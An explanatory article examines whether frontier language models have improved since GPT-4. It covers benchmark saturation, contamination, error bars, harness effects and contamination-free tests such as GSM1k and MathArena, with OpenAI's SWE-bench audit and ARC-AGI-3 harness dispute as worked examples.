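# Have frontier language models improved since 2023? The objective measures and what each can show

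## What counts as improvement since 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI released GPT-4, for a time the strongest LLM available, in March 2023, and the company and its rivals have released many successors since. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date frontier models. Since at least 2024, they have argued over whether these models are still improving, and how fast. Test results can settle part of that argument, but another part arises because people mean different things by "better".

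### The dispute over diminishing returns

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that progress was slowing. He plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from astronomy to law. Accuracy rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but barely changed with the GPT-4 Turbo version that OpenAI released thirteen months after GPT-4. Because a model near 100% has little left to gain, Marcus also plotted scores on the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, where models were still far behind bright humans. Those scores also rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and only modestly afterwards. He added that five to seven models had matched GPT-4 but none was clearly ahead, and that models still made stupid errors.

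Marcus's two plots are weak evidence of a change in the trend because both end with one company's revisions of a single model, and he called his evidence tentative. He had little else to plot because, for many tests, he could find no scores for the older models.

In March 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted the opposite. He expected people to look back at GPT-4 "relatively soon" as they then looked back at GPT-3, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*. Tom's Guide also quoted him calling GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again". Altman's company sells these models, and nobody could check his forecasts at the time.

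After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several newspapers and magazines revived the idea of a plateau. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, from the newsletter Obsolete, responds to that coverage rather than to Marcus by name, but it gives a fuller reply to his argument. It argues that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" if released today, citing a composite of benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) on which GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. It attributes the sense of a stall to reviewers comparing GPT-4 with much older technology but GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. It also acknowledges that GPT-5 might represent "a relative slowdown" from the earlier pace.

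The two sides were partly describing different years. Marcus's data ended in April 2024. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast that month.

Marcus has kept his view but changed his reasons for it. Later in 2024, in *CONFIRMED*, he cited a report that OpenAI's next model showed slowing gains. In 2025 he told *The New Yorker*, in a remark repeated in Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*, that he did not hear many companies calling the new models a lot more useful, even though they did better on benchmarks. In November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) granted that "there is an argument that things are improving" but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the money. His doubts had moved from what models can do to what users and investors get from them,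 and evidence against one doubt is not necessarily evidence against the other.

### Three claims, and what each test must hold fixed

Marcus's 2024 post also gives an example of efficiency being confused with capability. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in business and education, had said that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus correctly pointed out that the study behind the figure measured something else, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The study's best estimate was that this amount fell by half about every eight months, and the 5 and 14 months were the ends of its 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old result with an eighth of the computation, but this does not show that any model can do anything new.

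"Models have improved" can mean that the best available model can do more, that models can do more with the same resources, or that people get more done with them. Each meaning needs a different kind of test. In the table below, "harness" means the software around a model in a test: its prompts, tools and memory, and the limits on its attempts and time.

| Claim | Hold fixed | Let vary | Evidence of improvement |
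|---|---|---|---|
| The best available model does more | Questions, scoring rule, harness | The model, whatever it costs | It succeeds at more of the tasks |
| The same resources buy more | The score, or else the computation or money spent | The model and the methods behind it | The same score for less, or a higher score for the same outlay |
| People get more done | The people, their tasks, the standard of finished work | Whether they have a model, or which one | More or better work in the same time |

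Any of the three can be true without the others. A company can give buyers more for their money by cutting the price of an old model, even if the best models get no better. A new model can solve harder problems but cost ten times as much. Employees can get more from an unchanged model once they learn where it fails, or gain nothing from a stronger one if checking its work takes as long as doing it themselves. Obsolete itself cited an experiment suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while the programmers think the tools are helping.

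Writers on both sides shift between the claims. Obsolete's list of GPT-5's advantages includes the price of a million tokens alongside benchmark scores, though a lower price doesn't show greater ability. Marcus acknowledged to *The New Yorker* that the best model does more, but denied that people get much more done.

### How developers train and test models

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict each next token more accurately across a very large body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Reinforcement learning is easiest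 to apply to verifiable tasks, where software can check the result, such as writing code that must pass tests.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to produce an answer. The distinction matters more now than it did in 2023 because reasoning models have been common since late 2024. Developers train these models to write out long intermediate working before they answer, so the models use far more inference compute on hard questions. *Scaling* (Mollick, 2024) described this "thinking" as a second way to improve performance, alongside larger training runs. A comparison "at equal compute" therefore has to specify which kind of compute it equalises.

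Distinguishing the two stages also helps clarify the dispute over diminishing returns. In pretraining, prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve as compute grows, and each additional dollar always reduces it by less than the last. In that sense, returns have diminished from the start. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern uses the phrase more strictly, only for results worse than the known curve predicts. Marcus's plots could not test for that because they compared successive models without accounting for how much compute each used.

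Better data arrived in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) published OpenAI's record of prediction error for its pretrained models since GPT-3.5. The record uses log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. OpenAI computed it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Less than two weeks earlier, a Stanford study panel had judged that scaling was hitting limits,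 as Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report*.

Marcus was partly right, since pretraining did improve slowly in the period he was writing about. But Epoch AI's index began rising faster during that period, at roughly the time when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning were introduced. Kaplan stresses that pretraining error does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so a reader who watched only the pretraining curve would have missed those gains. The curve also measures only how well OpenAI's models predict OpenAI's code, and a model trained on more code could do better there without being any better at law.

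A finished model's test score depends on both the model and its harness. Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, can also raise the score without any change to the model. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods (explicit, rule-based programming) to products such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Such additions could help a product complete more tasks even if its language model had not improved. Testing every model with the same harness can isolate the model's contribution, though that harness may suit one model better than another. Giving each model the best harness built for it is fairer to the products people use, but part of any gain may then come from the harness.

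Benchmarks can also become less informative through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the highest achievable score that it no longer separates models. That ceiling can be lower than 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, so a model that hasn't seen the answers cannot score much above 93%. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers, which is why Marcus wrote in 2024 that a perfect MMLU score "might actually be suspicious".

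### Ranking models and measuring the distance between them

Suppose that all these problems are under control and three successive models score 50%, 70% and 85% on the same test. Their order is clear, but whether progress is slowing, the point at issue between Marcus and his critics, depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gains are 20 and then 15, a slowdown. In odds (right answers per wrong answer), the models score 1, 2.3 and 5.7, so the second gain is more than twice the first. On a logarithmic scale of odds, which is common in the statistics of exams, the two gains are nearly equal.

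Measuring how much better one model is than another, or whether gains are shrinking, requires an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Degrees Celsius are such a scale for temperature, but percentage points on a benchmark are probably not one for ability. Epoch AI used raw points for simplicity when it compared GPT-4 and GPT-5, but conceded that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. The first gain removes half of the remaining errors, while the second removes a tenth. Differences in difficulty between tests are also hard to measure. Lee observes that Humanity's Last Exam, a newer benchmark from MMLU's lead author and others, is plainly harder than MMLU, but that nobody has an obvious way to say how much harder.

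A claim that capabilities have "doubled" also requires a scale with a true zero. Celsius lacks one, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Hours, dollars and arithmetic operations have a true zero and equal steps, which is part of their appeal as units of progress. But those are equal steps of time, money or computation, and it is disputed whether any existing scale has equal steps of ability.

### When a lead may be chance

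Even a bare ranking can be wrong, because a test contains only some of the questions its makers might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score would move with a different draw. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Take a model that gets 80% right on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a much-used set of graduate-level science problems. The formula gives √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 74% to 86%.

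Suppose another model scores 83%, which is six more questions right. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is larger, about 3.9 points if we treat the two results as independent. Two equally able models would differ by 3 points or more, in either direction, in over 40% of comparisons. At these scores, a test would need about 1,300 questions for a 3-point lead to clear the usual 95% threshold. Much of the news about one release narrowly beating another concerns leads of this size. The gap between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, however, is far too wide for chance to explain.

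Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than comparing their averages. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is stronger, and Miller's paired method removes the noise that comes from shared difficulty. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in the example drops from 3.9 points to about 2.8, but the 3-point lead is still not statistically significant.

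Other corrections have the opposite effect. On a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, Miller found that the true standard error was nearly twice the naive one, because the translations are not independent questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, including the example here. Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

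A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists causes including random choice among likely tokens and small variations in hardware. Running the test several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where the questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test. Repeated runs can therefore show that one model is better on these 198 questions, but testers need more questions to show that it is better at graduate-level science. Adding questions would not help if their answers were in the training data.

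## Scores on fixed sets of questions and tasks

Arguments about progress since GPT-4 often rely on the same few benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI series. On each, scores started near the bottom of the range and rose steeply until there was little room left for improvement. This took about four years on MMLU and a few months on ARC-AGI-3, which was released in 2026.

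### MMLU and the life cycle of a benchmark

MMLU contains about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, each question with four options, so random guessing earns about 25%. When MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored highest, with 43.9%, and the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, according to Lee. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 93%, according to Epoch AI. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

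Even if models improved at a steady rate, their scores on a fixed set of questions would roughly follow an S-shaped curve. They gain few points while nearly every question is too hard for them, many once their ability is close to the difficulty of a typical question, and few again when only the hardest questions remain. GPT-4 missed 13.6% of the questions on MMLU, so a later model could score at most 13.6 points higher, however much better it was. GPT-4 had scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3. Marcus's 2024 plot of MMLU scores ended in the last part of the curve, where only small gains are possible.

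About 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, so the real room for improvement above GPT-4's score is about half of the 13.6 points between that score and 100%. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated the share of faulty questions in *Are We Done with MMLU?* by having 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. Some questions have no correct option, or more than one. Others lack context, such as an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" of a text the test-taker never sees. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the checked questions were faulty and 33% had a wrong official answer.

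Flawed questions can make scores on a benchmark level off far below 100%, which can look like a weakness shared by the models. Ten leading models all scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but between 86% and 93% when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions. The ranking also changed, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moving from 16th place to joint first.

A model can score above the ceiling that errors create. A perfect model that guessed at random on the faulty questions would get about a quarter of them, raising its score from 93.5% to about 95%. It could score higher still if it had memorised the wrong answers. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

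### GPQA Diamond and the measurement of saturation

The 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, also have four options each. They come from a larger set, GPQA, on which experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test's makers evaluated it in 2023. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 96.3% on the Diamond questions that autumn, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

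Vals AI, another independent tester, has also stopped using the test and archived its *GPQA Diamond* page. The top three models there, from three different companies, scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. One question is worth half a point, so these scores differ by a question or two.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to put a number on this condition. If the top models are statistically tied but far from the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated rather than saturated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

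R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference), and saturation = exp(−R²).

The saturation score is 1 for a complete tie and nearly 0 for a gap much larger than chance would explain. Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which is classed as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, which makes the error much larger. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the best model scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and the fifth best scores 93.7%. The index for these scores is 0.93 ("very high") using √198 as the number of questions, but 0.34 ("moderate") using 198. When Akhtar and colleagues changed this setting, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but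 the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The index is therefore safer to use for ranking benchmarks than for saying that half of them are saturated.

OpenAI's announcement also shows that two models can have nearly equal scores near the top of one test and still differ widely on another. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model in July 2026, scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 96.0%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test, Sol scored 22.4% and Astra scored 64.6%.

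### SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit

Multiple-choice exams are some distance from useful work, and SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to get closer. It consists of 500 real problems that users and developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before anyone fixed the problem, and has to write the fix. It never sees the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model must pass all of them. (Whether the project's maintainers would accept the fix is a separate matter.)

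*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) combines developers' own results with independent ones. In its series, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% in October 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August 2025. Progress then seemed to slow, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the models or the test had reached a limit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, blamed the test. OpenAI had helped to create it in 2024, and at that time three engineers had reviewed every problem. For the audit, the company took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

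- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that a correct fix need not have. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests cover things the report does not mention. One human fix had dealt with three separate bugs, and the tests check all three, but the model gets a description of only one.
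- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination, because GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some fixes from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended using a successor, SWE-bench Pro, until better tests exist.

OpenAI's engineers found flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems, or about 82. That is 16% of the whole test, even if they would have found nothing wrong with the other 362 problems, and it is well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives. A model with no inside knowledge should therefore have scored no more than about 84%. But in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in an independent tester's harness, according to Kaliaperumal. If it attempted all 500 problems, it failed about 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 or so that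 OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

The newer models may remember the fixes, they may have become good at guessing what maintainers' tests demand, or OpenAI's engineers may have been too strict. The score doesn't distinguish these explanations, so the rise from 80.9% to 97.0% is poor evidence of better coding. The earlier rise from 49.0% to 74.9% is better evidence because it stayed well below the 84% mark, although memory may have helped there too.

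This also weakens Kaliaperumal's estimate that the odds of solving a SWE-bench problem have multiplied by about 5.8 a year. Odds rise steeply as scores approach 100%. They tripled between 49.0% and 74.9% and grew almost elevenfold between 74.9% and 97.0%, so the doubtful part of the record contributes most to the trend.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be far harder than earlier maths tests. When it introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Expert mathematicians wrote new problems for it. A typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may run Python code as it works and must submit a short program that returns the answer. Each problem is worth one point, with no partial credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, the most difficult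 group. All but 12 of the 338 are private.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which corresponds to missing one of the 41 private problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0%. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's scores. But Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, so the access can't account for most of the rise.

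FrontierMath had many more errors than MMLU. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores for all models and left their ranking largely unchanged. Comparing an old score on the first version with a new one on the second therefore exaggerates progress, though not by much here, because more than half of the original problems were sound and the models of 2024 failed nearly all of those too.

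Tier 4 has so few problems that an error in grading one of them can noticeably change a model's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a grading program was found in January 2026 to have rejected correct answers that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 gave to one problem. Correcting the error raised each model's score by about two points.

### ARC-AGI and the effect of the harness

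The ARC-AGI benchmarks, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consist of puzzles that people find easy and that require no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

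Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, and ten entries on that page have scored exactly 98.5% since June 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median number among the human testers who completed it. OpenAI has estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, so a perfect score is well beyond ordinary human performance.

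ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models scored below 1% in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. In September, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, and OpenAI noted in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. When OpenAI investigated Sol's poor result, it found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of that record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the harness kept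 the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize later began to report results from a similarly adapted harness alongside the standard ones.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |
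| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Hidden | 70.3% | 100% |

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the 70.3% from ARC Prize, whose own results page lists only the 100% and doesn't name the harness.

With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which accounts for 55 of the 92 points in OpenAI's comparison. The change of harness accounts for the other 37. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the mismatch in harnesses, but its title overstates the effect.

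ARC Prize told The Decoder that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, and that it believes a truly general AI should manage under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning and run that way in its products, so the standard setup tests a weakened version that nobody uses. Which side is right depends on whether the question is about models or products.

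The amount of reasoning the testers allowed Astra affected its score much less in the adapted harness than in the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting. In the adapted harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extended reasoning switched off.

Staff at Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported a more extreme result of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. If that result holds on the hidden games, Opus 5 could already do in July most of what Astra did in September. But a developer can tune a harness to the games ARC Prize has published, and a harness that contains much of a game's strategy leaves less for the model to work out.

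### How much of the rise could better elicitation explain?

Testers in 2023 and 2024 had cruder harnesses and less experience of getting good work out of models, so some of the rise in scores since then may come from better testing. To judge how much, readers can compare the rise on each benchmark with the largest change testers have produced in one model's score by altering only the harness, the prompt or the settings.

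| Benchmark | Rise in the best score | Effect of setup on a single model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and GPQA Diamond | 39% (2023) to 96% (2026) | 6 points, within chance |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49% (2024) to 97% (2026) | Up to 15% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.4% to 100% (both 2026) | 37 points, or 70 on Strands Agents' figures |

The figures for GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified come from Epoch AI. On GPQA Diamond, its testers tried several prompts and settings with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions. Prompts mattered more for older models, but GPT-4's 39% already came from a prompt with worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Differences of this size from prompts and settings could not explain a rise of 57 points.

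Harnesses matter much more when a model has to carry out a long task with tools. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, and that weaker models were the most sensitive. Even if the 15% is read as percentage points, which gives the larger effect, it would account for less than a third of the 48-point rise since October 2024. The share could be larger if the harnesses used in 2024 were worse than any that Epoch AI tried.

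In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness, along with the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use, and scores improved significantly. It reran the important models and removed the older results from its main chart. If it had added the new scores to the old series, the chart would have shown a jump in February caused by the upgrade rather than by a new model.

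The harness might account for a large part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, but no single figure captures its share. The adapted harness added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 37 to Astra's on the hidden ones. Better memory helps a model more if the model can use it well, so the gain from the harness is partly due to the model. ARC-AGI-3 also covers only a few months of 2026. Better elicitation can explain some of the most dramatic gains in recent headlines, a moderate part of the progress on software tasks and very little of the progress on exam questions since 2023.

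### Comparing generations, and who chooses the benchmarks

In 2025 Epoch AI tried to determine whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It could not use the same benchmarks for both comparisons, because most of those on which GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level were saturated before GPT-5 came out. So for each comparison it chose benchmarks that AI researchers cited widely at the time, particularly those on which the earlier model had struggled.

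It found large gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If anything, it understated the second gain, because on three tests it had no results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and used later versions, one of them from April 2024. METR's estimate of how long a task a model can complete, the only measure it cited that covers all three models, grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

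The choice of tests weakens this comparison, as Epoch AI partly acknowledged when it called its approach naive. Researchers cite benchmarks that separate the models of the day, so those benchmarks are neither trivial nor impossible for those models. Selecting the ones on which the earlier model scored poorly then leaves the later model plenty of room to improve, so almost any pair of successive generations would show large gains. If progress had been half as fast, researchers would have kept each benchmark for longer, OpenAI might have waited longer to name a model GPT-5, and the chart could have looked much the same.

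So the comparison cannot show that the pace of improvement held steady, but it does show that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 on these benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks doesn't change how a model scores on a given set of questions. It does affect how well the improvement represents other things people might want from a model.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that the saturated benchmarks share three features: their tasks are text-only, easy to grade, and doable by human experts in several hours. It argues that new tests should drop at least one of these features. At a retreat, Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part is first used. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

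Models also still score well below 100% on some difficult text benchmarks. When Humanity's Last Exam was released in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, and Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7% by April 2026, according to Lee. OpenAI's table from September lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, with tools, and 57.2% for OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath.

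## Tests whose answers could not have been in the training data

A model can raise its score on an old benchmark by remembering the answers, which is one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Testers can rule this out by asking questions whose answers nobody had published when the model's training ended. They can write new questions that closely resemble old ones, wait for new exams, ask about events that have not happened yet, or use research problems that nobody has solved.

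Contamination distorts a comparison over time only if it helps one model more than another. It usually favours the newer model, because a benchmark's questions spread across the web after publication and end up in later training data. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 could not have been trained on GPQA, which was published that November, but any 2026 model could have been. Comparing models on old questions may therefore exaggerate progress.

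### Newly written twins of old questions

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that the questions had been in the models' training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. People wrote all of them without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

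Models might do worse on the new set because it is harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked its difficulty. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and another model whose training data predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

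Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and almost every Phi and Mistral model scored lower. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, had little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Microsoft's small model Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

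Memorised questions probably explain only part of these drops. A model that has memorised a text assigns it an unusually high probability, but the probability that models assigned to the GSM8k questions had a correlation of only 0.36 with the size of their drops. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained their models on similar problems, or released whichever version scored best on GSM8k.

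GSM1k supports using 2023 scores as the starting point for the comparison, because it shows that the leading models of GPT-4's generation did not get their GSM8k scores by memorizing answers. It cannot show much about progress since then, because school arithmetic is now too easy to separate frontier models. The method also looks only for a drop in score from GSM8k to GSM1k, so it would miss the effect of practice on word problems if that practice raised both scores equally.

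### Exams held after training ended

Mathematics competitions set new problems every year, and their organisers check that the problems are original. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses these problems as a continuing test, running models within a few hours to a few days of each competition, which leaves developers too little time to train on them. On most competitions, each model answers every question four times and receives the average score. For written proofs, two people grade each solution independently without knowing which model wrote it. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, records when each problem first appeared, so testers can limit a model's score to problems newer than its training data.

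MathArena also estimates how much memorization helped models on older exams. Because one year's exam can be harder than another's, Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' results to work out how a model's 2024 and 2025 scores should compare on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less prominent competition. If memorization had inflated GPQA Diamond scores by 20 points, it would account for about a third of the 57-point rise since 2023.

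On the HMMT exam of February 2025, models released before September 2024, including GPT-4o, scored less than 10%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which also came out before the exam, did much better. GPT-5 later scored 88.3%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of contestants, but OpenAI released it six months after the exam, so the answers could have been in its training data.

The US mathematical olympiad (USAMO) allows a clean comparison between models a year apart. Contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In March 2025, the best model available scored just under 5%, or about 2 of the 42 points. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an expanded MathArena, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, or 40 points, in March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, but it was released in April, after the exam.

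In 2026, a jury of three language models graded the proofs, then people reviewed every solution and changed few grades. The jury's combined score for each of its own three members was within a point of the final score. Individually, though, two of the judges overrated their own proofs, Claude Opus 4.6 by about 12 points (58.9% against a final score of 47.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11. Every grader scored GPT-5.4's proofs within a point of the final score.

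Six problems are too few to rank similar models, as *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges, but neither luck nor an easier exam could plausibly explain a rise from 2 points to 40. How much ability changed is harder to say, because a modest improvement can raise a score steeply once a model is close to solving the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* says that in March 2025, o3-mini and similar models already seemed to have much of what many of the USAMO problems required. According to the article, minor improvements were expected to be enough, so it was not very informative when Google's Deep Think system did well on that year's olympiads.

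New exams can also contain old material. Using an AI search tool, Balunovic and colleagues found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT 2025. Most of the matched exam problems were among the easier ones, and they did not affect the overall results.

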